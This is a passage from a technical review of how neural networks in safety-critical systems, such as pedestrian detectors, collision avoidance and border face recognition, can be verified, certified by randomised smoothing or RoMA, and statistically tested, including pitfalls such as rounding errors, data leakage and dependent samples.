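The competition's closest equivalent to a pedestrian detector was a simplified version of YOLO, a popular object detector, for pictures of only 52 by 52 pixels. The property to prove was that, after any permitted change to the picture, at least one of the detector's boxes would still report the same object with enough confidence. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases. Such a proof guarantees that no permitted change makes the detector miss the object, but the detector could still report a second object that does not exist and make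 the car brake unnecessarily.

Some researchers describe more natural changes with a second network, a generator, that produces images. In one benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle ahead. Another network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays within a permitted error. The winning verifier proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. Such a proof covers every image the generator can produce from inputs in the given ranges. Checking whether those images resemble real roads requires evidence from real cameras.

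A user can also prove a property that is too weak. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, tested networks that infer from brain signals which movement a person is imagining. He calculated a Lipschitz constant L for each of nine test subjects and certified that a small disturbance of size ε could not move the outputs by more than L × ε. The certificates held for all nine subjects, but the most harmful disturbance of size 0.25 that he found reduced classification accuracy by 25.7%.

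These findings are consistent. If the certificate limits the movement of the outputs to 25 and the correct class leads by only 2, the predicted class can change while the outputs stay well within the limit. A proof of local robustness compares the movement with the lead, which Bindra's certificates never did. His experiment is therefore a warning about vague certificates and does not undermine proofs that the class stays the same. An auditor who receives a certificate has to check exactly which inequality it proves.

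### Checking every input

If a network has only a few inputs and each can take a limited number of values, a developer can run the network on every combination instead of computing bounds. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, did this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, the family that ACAS Xu belongs to. One system gives advice on turning and the other on climbing or descending.

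For the turning system, the developers used 32 distances, 41 directions to the other aircraft and 41 relative headings, which make a grid of 53,792 combinations. They trained 40 small networks, one for each pairing of a time to closest approach with a previous piece of advice, and compared every answer with the original table. The networks agreed with the table in 99.65% of cases on average. The developers stored the remaining cases, with the correct advice, in a small lookup table that they call a safety net. In use, the program checks the safety net first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. The combined system therefore matches the original table at every point of the grid.

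The climbing system has about four million combinations for each of its nine networks, which were right in 97.77% of cases. Its networks and safety net together take up 223 mebibytes, and the turning system takes up less than five mebibytes. A version based purely on tables would need at least four gibibytes, but a current flight computer has only about half a gibibyte of memory. The idea of a safety net dates from 2021, but the earlier developers did not release their code. They used verifiers to cover the continuous ranges between the table's values. Christensen and colleagues instead check individual points and map each real flight situation to the nearest one.

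This is as close to a complete guarantee as any method in this section gets, but "correct" only means that the system agrees with the table, so any bad advice in the table remains. Both systems are also reduced models. The turning system assumes that each aircraft flies at 200 feet per second, and a comparable grid for the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system.

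The method can't be used on networks that take images as input. Even the small greyscale picture from the introduction has more possible versions than any computer could list. The developers would also need the right answer for every version, and no such table exists for faces, mammograms or street scenes. The method could still be useful for a small network at a later stage of a car's processing, such as one that calculates how hard to brake from a few measured distances and speeds.

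### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers with unlimited precision, but the computer in a product rounds its results. In exact arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 equals 1. A computer that works from left to right in double precision, a standard number format, gets 0 because the format cannot store the last digit of 2^53 + 1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. In single precision, which uses half as many bits, the same happens with 2^24 in place of 2^53.

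A neuron adds up many products, and graphics processors do this in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines, or even on one machine at different times. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network and still give wrong bounds for the program in use. They tested several well-known verifiers and misled all of them. A dishonest developer could exploit this gap to hide harmful behaviour from an auditor.

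The danger seems much smaller for networks that nobody has manipulated. Murray examined three image classifiers with a certifier that uses exact arithmetic and had been proved correct. He found false certificates, but only for changes of between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. His search found no test picture with a false certificate at the usual limits for these networks, which are between 0.141 and 0.3. The search could have missed some, and the certifier does not check whether the rounding errors are small enough.

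Murray therefore built a certifier that also calculates how far rounding could move the outputs for any input within the limit. The leading class must be ahead by enough to cover both this error and the effect of changing the picture. The extra requirement eliminated few certificates, except on the CIFAR-10 network, where measurements made before release restored most of those lost. The method covers simple networks with fully connected layers and assumes standard rounding. Murray checked its mathematics with a proof assistant, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

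The check takes only milliseconds, so a product could run it on each new picture and refer doubtful cases to a person. This would cover pictures that auditors can't check in advance, though a stable answer may still be wrong.

The organisers of VNN-COMP changed their rules in 2026 to deal with rounding. They now run the network on each counterexample in one fixed software environment and no longer accept inputs slightly outside the permitted set. This makes the scoring repeatable, though Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample may work in one environment and fail in another. The changes apply only to counterexamples and do not extend proofs about a network to the program in a product.

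Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as another way to obtain proofs that hold in use. A developer who keeps ordinary arithmetic should state the processor, number format and software versions for which a proof is valid, or show that its margin exceeds any possible rounding error. Otherwise, a new graphics library could invalidate the guarantee even if the network's weights stay the same.

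## Robustness estimates from random perturbations

An auditor who has only black-box access, or whose verifier runs out of time, can make thousands of randomly altered copies of a picture, run the network on each, and count how often the answer changes.

Researchers draw two guarantees from such counts. Randomised smoothing gives a high-confidence guarantee against every small change to the picture. RoMA, the method Levy and Perl recommend to regulators, gives the probability that a random change causes an error. Suppose one altered copy in a million makes a pedestrian detector miss a man on a crossing. The error probability is then very low, but a guarantee against every change would be false. Dirt on the lens will hardly ever produce that copy, but an attacker can search for it.

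### A vote under noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave smoothing its standard form. A program adds random noise to every pixel, runs the network on the noisy picture, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent answer. The noise follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. If the winning answer has a share of at least p of the votes, and p is above one half, no change to the picture smaller than

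R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a normally distributed value stays below 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius R is therefore about 1.16.

The formula assumes the worst network that fits the votes. In that network, a flat boundary separates the noisy pictures that get the winning answer from those that don't, and the attacker moves the picture straight towards that boundary. Moving it a distance d lowers the winning answer's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 1 lowers the share from 99% to 63%, and a move of 1.16 lowers it to 50%, where another answer can win. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius.

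The program can't try every possible noise pattern, so it has to estimate p. In the 2019 experiments, it guessed the winner from 100 noisy copies of each picture, then used 100,000 new copies to calculate a lower bound for the winner's share. The chance of a false certificate was at most 0.1% per picture, which allows about a thousand false certificates in a million pictures. With 10,000 copies, about 9,930 have to agree before the program can use 0.99 as the lower bound for p.

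Distance here means the square root of the sum of all squared changes in pixel values. A radius of 1 lets an attacker change one value from 0 to 255, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over a colour picture with 150,528 values, each value can change by less than one step.

### What a smoothing certificate costs

*Position* (2025) explains that smoothing turns the model into a new classifier, and that the guarantee applies to that classifier. The new classifier takes a vote over randomly perturbed copies of each picture. If a carmaker certifies this classifier but installs the original network, which processes each picture once, the certificate does not cover its product.

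Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to hold a vote with 100 copies of a picture, and a car at 50 km/h travels about two metres in that time. The program also abstained on 12% of pictures because no answer was far enough ahead. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can force abstentions with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius. An abstention at a border gate sends the traveller to an officer, but a car has to act without an answer.

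Auditors also need to check which votes the program counts. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines systems that discard noisy copies when the network's confidence is low. In a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the winner gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at a distance of 0.1. If the program counts the discarded copies in the total and also uses the runner-up's share, the radius is exactly 0.1.

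Noise hides details that the network needs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best 2019 classifier for a radius of 1 got 57% of ordinary pictures right. Its certified accuracy was 37%, meaning that 37% of the pictures had both a correct answer and a certificate of at least that radius. Developers have since improved on this by placing a denoiser, a second network that removes noise, in front of the classifier. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, compared fixed noise levels with a method that predicts a suitable level for each picture. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports higher figures for a method that deals with the difference between denoised and ordinary pictures.

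| Certified accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Denoising, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Noise level predicted for each picture | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing* | 79 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 0 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The zero in the first row results from the limited number of samples. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies agree, the lower bound for the share is only 99.93%, which limits the radius to 3.2σ, or 1.6. Even the best method in the table fails to certify a correct answer at radius 1 for more than a third of the pictures. In a mammogram, noise at these levels would probably hide the tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer.

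Denoising is also slow. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports about 26 minutes per ImageNet picture, against three minutes for plain smoothing. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, say that smoothing usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 network runs per picture and that developers normally have to train the network on noisy pictures too. Their faster method treats the network as roughly linear near the picture and draws its samples from an approximate distribution. It is up to 494 times faster on small devices, but an auditor would need evidence that the approximation matches how the network actually classifies noisy copies of the picture.

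A classifier that always gives the same answer is useless, but it can score high on certified robustness because no change to the input alters its answer. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) therefore recommends reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, found that training methods that raised the average certified radius made networks less robust on hard images. A mammogram network could have a high average radius from scans of clearly healthy breasts but no certificate for scans with faint tumours.

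### RoMA and gRoMA

Under the scheme Levy and Perl propose, developers would use two existing tools to check a system against the authority's limits. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed the first for errors that are too rare to count directly. It examines one picture at a time:

1. The tool makes random copies of the picture, typically 1,000, and changes each pixel value by no more than a set amount.
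2. For each copy, it records the highest confidence score that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, it replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, the Box-Cox transformation, with λ chosen to make the scores as nearly normal as possible. If they fail the test again, the tool stops without a result.
4. From the mean and standard deviation, it calculates how likely a score is to exceed a threshold such as 60%.

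Levy and Katz do not count wrong answers with confidence below the threshold, because they expect a system with such low confidence to warn its operator, which a driverless car does not have.

For one picture, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, so the threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an error probability of about 4%. For another picture, after the transformation, the threshold was 3.71 standard deviations above the mean. A normally distributed value exceeds that about once in 10,000 draws, so an auditor who counted errors in 1,000 copies would probably have found none.

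RoMA relies heavily on the transformation. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 13% of the test pictures produced normally distributed scores without it. With it, RoMA gave a result in 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. If the remaining pictures are the fragile ones, the average overstates the network's robustness.

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA from single pictures to whole categories by running it on a sample of correctly classified pictures and averaging the results. With 100 pictures per category, the average robustness scores on CIFAR-10 ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. The aeroplane pictures all showed one type of airliner, so that score does not cover aeroplanes in general.

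gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is too high by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). With 100 pictures and a permitted error of five percentage points, the bound is 61%, which gives almost no assurance. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz obtained probabilities below 0.16% by assuming that the scores are normally distributed and stay within five standard deviations of their mean. The 2021 results for another network make the assumption of normality doubtful. Its scores for trucks averaged 99.39% with a standard deviation of 4.26 points, and they can't have been normally distributed because no score can exceed 100%.

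### The comparison with exact counts

In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared RoMA with Exact Count, which splits the input range until each part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe and then adds up the unsafe parts. Exact Count finished on six small artificial networks in 4 to 62 minutes. RoMA took about eight minutes for each and differed from the exact result by at most one percentage point. On five of the ACAS Xu networks, Exact Count had no result after 24 hours, while RoMA took less than 16 minutes.

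Levy and Perl name ACAS Xu as a system small enough for exact counting, but it was too large in these tests. The agreement within one percentage point therefore covers only the six artificial networks, which failed on between 10.6% and 95% of inputs. RoMA estimated the safest network's failure rate at 9.6% instead of 10.6%. That error matters little at such a high failure rate, but one percentage point is ten million times a limit of 10⁻⁹, so the comparison provides no evidence about rare failures.

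### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate their certificate with an automatic emergency brake. They adopt aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. The developer multiplies the failure probability under each disturbance by a weight for how often that disturbance occurs, and the sum must not exceed 10⁻⁹. If the weights were 0.1 for glare, 0.01 for scratches and 1 for sensor noise, failure probabilities of 4 × 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ respectively would reach the limit exactly.

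Levy and Perl give a number only for the weight of sensor noise, which is 1 because the noise is always present. They report no measured failure rate for any braking network, so the example explains the procedure but does not show that a network could pass. gRoMA also estimates failures per altered picture, while the limit is per hour. With a weight of 1, the formula equates the two rates, even though a camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 in an hour.

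### From a thousand samples to one in a billion

A normally distributed value exceeds its mean by six standard deviations about once in a billion draws. The largest of 1,000 samples usually lies only a little more than three standard deviations above the mean, so RoMA has to extrapolate beyond that. A normality test can reveal a bad fit only where there are data, so it can't confirm that the distribution is still normal far beyond them.

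Suppose one altered copy in 100,000 contains noise that makes the network confidently give a wrong answer. A sample of 1,000 copies will miss it 99% of the time. The sampled scores could then pass the normality test and yield an estimate of one failure in a billion, which is 10,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, causing the tool to certify an unsafe system.

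Levy and Perl also write that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. For a margin of 10⁻⁹, it is ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, which a camera taking 30 a second would need more than two billion years to collect. They concede that the inequality is very conservative, but less conservative methods would still need billions of cases.

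### Which disturbances, and whose

The published RoMA experiments on images mostly used uniform noise, which changes each pixel independently by a small amount. Glare instead brightens a whole region, and a scratch blurs or covers neighbouring pixels. RoMA accepts other distributions, so a developer could simulate both, but the resulting probability would be only as realistic as the simulation. Because gRoMA starts from correctly classified pictures, a detector that misses one pedestrian in 20 in clear conditions could still get a robustness score of 99.9%. An auditor has to account for those misses before using the score to estimate a failure rate.

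When the scores fail the normality test, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores pass, and marking the rest of the range as uncertified. This conflicts with their own principle that an authority sets the range in advance. A developer could get a certificate covering the disturbances that suit the method but not the ones that worried the authority.

Levy and Perl deliberately exclude attackers because RoMA treats failures as random faults, as aviation engineers do. This is reasonable for sensor noise in a car, but an impostor at a border gate acts on purpose, and the probability of an error under random noise doesn't limit what that person can achieve. Smoothing covers small changes chosen by an attacker, but a mask alters far more of the picture than any radius in the table allows.

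## Statistical tests on fresh data

To estimate how many cancers a network will miss next year, an auditor can collect mammograms at random from the women a hospital screens, run the network on them and count the errors. If the developers have not seen these mammograms, this gives an error rate for the whole application domain. Tests on altered copies of old images reveal little about this rate.

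*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) argues that such a test should be mandatory in every conformity assessment. Nobody can work out in advance what a large network will learn, so the paper proposes that auditors measure its performance, much as doctors measure the effect of a drug in a randomised trial. Doms works at TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company that has turned the idea into an audit catalogue. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presented the first edition, which covered only low-risk applications. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the second and lists mistakes the company's auditors have found.

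The catalogue's central concept is *functional trustworthiness*. To establish it, an auditor needs an application domain defined so that it can be sampled, minimum performance requirements derived from the risks, and a statistical test on independent samples.

### Defining the domain and the requirements

TÜV Austria uses what it calls a stochastic application domain definition ("stochastic" means involving chance). It has three parts:

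- the process that produces the data, and the setting in which people use the system;
- the technical conditions for recording an input, such as resolution and lighting;
- the sampling plan, meaning how someone with access to the whole domain would draw independent samples from it.

Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that finds scratches in the paint of metal parts. A factory can use the first two parts of the definition to decide whether its machine and photographs fall within the domain. The sampling plan determines what the measured accuracy means. Suppose 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. If auditors pick parts at random and measure an accuracy of 80%, the network may have been right about every blue part and wrong about every red one. If they pick equal numbers of each colour, 80% means that the network was right about at least 60% of the red parts. But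 the figure no longer describes accuracy on the factory's output, which would be 92% for a network that is right about all blue parts and 60% of red ones.

The minimum performance requirements come from a risk analysis. Engineers usually treat the likelihood of a component's failure as given when they assess risks. For networks, Nessler and colleagues instead have the developer first set a limit on how likely each kind of harm may be, and these limits become the performance requirements. TÜV Austria's auditors have met developers who measured only overall accuracy, without separating missed cases from false alarms, which carry different risks.

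### Testing against a requirement

Suppose the requirement is an accuracy of 90%, and a network classifies 94 of 100 samples correctly. The auditor has to rule out that an inadequate network was lucky, so the test starts from the assumption that the true accuracy is at most 90% (the null hypothesis). If it is exactly 90%, the probability of at least 94 correct answers is

p = Σ C(100, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(100−k), summed over k from 94 to 100,

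where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of 100. The result, called the p-value, is 0.117. Auditors commonly reject the null hypothesis only if the p-value is no higher than 0.05, so this network fails. With 188 correct answers out of 200, also 94%, the p-value is 0.032 and the network passes.

| Samples | Correct | 95% lower bound for accuracy | p-value | Chance of passing if true accuracy is 94% |
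|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 88.5% | 0.117 | 28% |
| 200 | 188 | 90.4% | 0.032 | 58% |

The 5% limit protects the public, because a network that falls short of the requirement passes at most one time in 20, but it doesn't protect the developer of a good network. As the last column shows, a network whose true accuracy is 94% would fail the test more than 40% of the time with 200 samples and slightly more than 10% of the time with 400. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that a network is inadequate, and a developer with a good network has a reason to pay for a larger sample. TÜV Austria's list of mistakes includes test sets too small for a confident conclusion.

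### The rule of three

For rare and serious errors, auditors hope to see no failures at all. If each trial fails with probability p, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the failure rate were any higher, the probability of n successes in a row would be below 5%.

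*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who report no deaths or complications among their patients. After 30 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be almost 10%. An auditor needs 300 cases without an error to show that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A single error raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would then need about 4,700 cases for 0.1%.

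### One failure in a billion hours

The same rule applies to hours of operation. Critical aircraft functions must fail less than once in a billion hours. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit, testers would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years with one copy, or 342 years with a thousand copies running at once.

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) uses a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. If software just met this target, testers running ten copies would wait 114,155 years on average for one failure, and one failure is not enough for a good estimate. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

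Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no knowledge and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

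The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. An observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours to give even odds to a billion more.

Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at the target rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the target is not absurdly strict. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to avoid the long test, and the two papers examine the main ones.

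Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Developers usually repair a network by retraining it, which can change its output for any input, so the count of hours without failure has to start again.

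Redundancy helps most when programs fail independently. If three programs vote, and each independently fails once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But in experiments, programs written by separate teams failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Testing whether joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system. Networks trained on the same street scenes probably share weaknesses too, and all three might miss the same half-hidden pedestrian.

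A good track record adds little assurance. Even if a development method has succeeded on all ten past projects, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next one to succeed with probability only 11/12. Mathematical proofs help with some properties, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate.

These arguments concern ordinary software but apply at least as strongly to networks, which auditors understand less well. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level but also acknowledges that testers can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability this way. Strigini (2025) suggests writing out the probabilistic argument behind a claim in full, which can show that the claim is outlandish but that a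 more modest one is within reach. For a border gate, a false match rate of 0.1% is an example of a more modest claim.

### Leaked test data

Every calculation so far assumes that the test data are new to the network and its developers. If information about the test data reaches the training process, which researchers call data leakage, the network scores better in the test than it will in use.

Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known case in which researchers trained a network called CheXNet to detect pneumonia. The researchers randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, using 80% for training and 20% for validation. Many patients had X-rays in both sets, so the network could use features of a particular patient instead of signs of disease. Its performance fell when the researchers corrected the split.

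TÜV Austria's auditors have found similar mistakes in commercial systems. Some developers had put frames of the same video into both the training and the test data. Others had scaled the data or selected features before the split, so the test data influenced how the training data were prepared. Collecting the examples of each class from a different source can also cause problems. If the recordings of one bird species are in one audio format and those of another species are in a second, a network can score well by recognising the format.

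In face recognition, leakage matters most when the permitted error rate is very low. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, found that a widely used training set contained many of the people in a popular family of test sets. They trained networks on equally large sets with and without this overlap. The overlap raised accuracy by 0.04 to 1.01 percentage points, with larger effects on harder tests.

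In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) measured how testing on people from the training data affects a system with a fixed false match rate. The operator of a border gate, for example, chooses a threshold, the similarity score above which two pictures count as the same person, so that false matches stay below a target. Because the network has learned to tell the people in its training data apart, it rarely gives a high score to pictures of two different people from that data. If the same people appear in the test, a lower threshold seems to meet the target, and the gate appears to reject few honest travellers.

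Dai and colleagues removed from the test everyone who seemed to be in the network's training data, without changing the network. The false non-match rate rose by a factor of 3.6 at a false match rate of one in 10,000, and by a factor of 13.9 at one in a million. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. The overlap was extreme, because the test used an older training set in which 88.6% of the identities seemed to match. On IJB-C, a standard benchmark, the search flagged 14.3% of the people, although the creators of the training data had tried to remove them. A manual check of 100 flagged people suggested that the true share was about 10%.

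Leakage also distorts comparisons between products, because their training sets overlap with the test data to different degrees. Removing the overlapping people halved the lead that one of Dai and colleagues' networks had over a public one.

### Dependent samples and wrong labels

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can film a pedestrian for three seconds and produce 90 test images, but if the detector misses her in one frame it will probably miss her in the next. Statisticians express this with a correlation ρ between the results in a group of m images. The n images are then worth only about

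n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 pedestrians, 100 images of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 images are worth about 198. An auditor who counted them as independent would report a margin of error seven times too small.

Tests of face recognition compare each person with many others, which also makes the results dependent. IJB-C contains 15.6 million comparisons between different people, but only 3,531 people. Dai and colleagues estimate that at a false match rate of one in a million, these comparisons provide as much information as 2.7 million independent ones.

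Wrong labels limit the error rates an auditor can confirm. Suppose a network gives the wrong yes-or-no answer in 1% of cases, and the labels are wrong in 2% of cases, independently of the network. The measured error rate is then 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02, or almost 3%, about three times the true rate. If the same radiologists labelled the training and the test data, the test can instead underestimate the error rate, because the network may have learned to miss the same cancers as they did, and the test would count those misses as correct answers.

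At very low error rates, a few wrong labels can decide the result. With 15.6 million comparisons, a false match rate of one in a million allows 15 false matches. If one person appears in the data under two names, comparisons between the two names score very high and count as false matches. A few such people could account for all 15. The auditor would then set the threshold too high and overestimate how often the gate rejects honest travellers.

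### Repeated tests and small groups

If a developer submits 20 inadequate versions of a network, and each has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the test is repeated on the same data, the developer can also use each result to adapt the next version to the test set. Nessler and colleagues therefore reject a fixed official test set for certification. They accept such sets in research, where the aim is to compare methods, but they expect information about an official set to leak into training eventually. Auditors should draw the test samples after training is finished.

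Testing several requirements at once creates a similar risk. If a network falls just short of each of ten requirements and the auditor tests them separately at the 5% level, it has up to a 40% chance of passing at least one test, assuming the tests are independent. The probability of at least one false pass is called the family-wise error rate. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With two requirements, each p-value would have to be at most 0.025, and the network that passed with 0.032 would fail.

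Schweighofer and colleagues want auditors to control the family-wise error rate. This is necessary if the certificate lists each property separately, or if a developer can try again after failing. If a network must pass every test to be certified, the correction adds little protection, because a network that misses one requirement passes the test for that requirement at most 5% of the time. The larger risk in that case is that a good network fails. One with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35% chance of passing them all.

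Testing requirements for subgroups takes many more samples. Suppose 3,000 travellers pass through a gate without an error, and 2% of them belong to a particular ethnic group. The upper bound on the error rate is 0.1% for all travellers, but about 5% for the 60 members of the group. To lower the group's bound to 1%, the auditor needs 300 members, which means about 15,000 travellers chosen at random. Auditors can instead recruit more people from the group and reduce their weight in the overall result. Nessler and colleagues allow this if the developer can justify the mathematics.

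*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of research on testing, reports that small samples make real differences harder to detect and make those that researchers do detect look larger than they are. An auditor who finds a large difference between two small groups should collect more data before estimating its size.

### When the domain changes

A test result applies only to the domain the samples came from. TÜV Austria's auditors have examined systems that developers trained and tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but wanted to sell across Europe. In other cases, developers had simulated difficult operating conditions with image filters and never tested the systems under real ones.

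Schweighofer and colleagues give an inequality for how much such a shift can matter:

|error rate in use − error rate in the test| ≤ d.

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to the same set of inputs. If 5% of the test pictures show night scenes but 25% of those in use do, d is at least 0.2. If d is exactly 0.2, a measured error rate of 2% could rise to 22%. The inequality assumes that the right answer for a given picture stays the same. It is hard to use for images, because nobody can calculate d from a few thousand pictures. A new camera with a slightly different noise pattern could bring d close to 1, which would make the bound useless even if the network worked as well as before.

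### What "representative" means for images

The AI Act requires test data to be "sufficiently representative". Nessler and colleagues considered this phrase in the draft law meaningless unless the samples are drawn at random from a well-defined distribution. One objection is that nobody can define such a distribution for images, since auditors have no list of all possible street scenes and their probabilities to check a sample against.

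Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, tries to make test data more representative of the domain where a network will be used. Suppose a network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. At Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Wiesbrock wants developers to estimate such proportions for the whole domain. For an automatic train, they would list types of track, signals, weather and obstacles, estimate how often each occurs and how they depend on each other, and let a program draw test cases in the right proportions. They would also keep dividing the domain into finer classes until the network is equally likely to fail on every case within a class. He concedes that this is hardly possible in practice,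 but considers a rough model better than none.

According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency also plans to define representative data as data sampled from a prescribed distribution, and to have applicants check this with statistical tests. That is feasible for a few measured quantities such as distance and speed. For inputs that are harder to describe, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) allows developers to justify their coverage of the domain in words. Its simplest numerical check divides the domain into a grid and tests whether every cell contains data. A data set can pass this check with one picture of fog and a million of sunshine, so good coverage does not make an error rate measured on that data valid.

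Nessler and colleagues agree that no formula can define a realistic domain, so they ask for a written procedure for drawing samples, clear enough that independent experts would understand it in the same way. Schweighofer and colleagues accept that readers will still interpret such a procedure a little differently. They borrow a solution from product liability law, where courts judge a label or a warning by what an average consumer would expect. They define the true domain as what average informed users would together understand from the definition.

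This works better for deciding what belongs to the domain than for deciding how common it is. Two experts may agree that a pedestrian detector must work in fog, while one tests it with 1% foggy pictures and the other with 10%. If the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 20% in fog, the first expert measures a miss rate of 1.2% and the second 2.9%. The sampling plan can settle the proportions if someone carries it out in the real world. An auditor who records every hundredth traveller at a border for a year, or every woman who attends screening, gets them right without having to estimate them. For a car that will drive in cities where it has never been, the auditor still has to judge the proportions.

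Even a perfectly representative sample leaves out attackers, whose manipulated inputs usually lie outside the intended domain, as Nessler and colleagues point out.

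## Stress tests and simulated attacks

Random samples contain no inputs made by attackers and few from freak storms or faulty scanners, so testers have to create such inputs to find out how the network handles them. Some add fog or noise to pictures, and others run a program that searches for the most damaging change.

### How the search works

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning system give a wrong output. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual, narrower definition for images, which is a picture x′ that the network misclassifies and that lies within a distance ε of a natural picture x. A common limit is ε = 8/255, which allows each pixel value to change by at most eight brightness steps.

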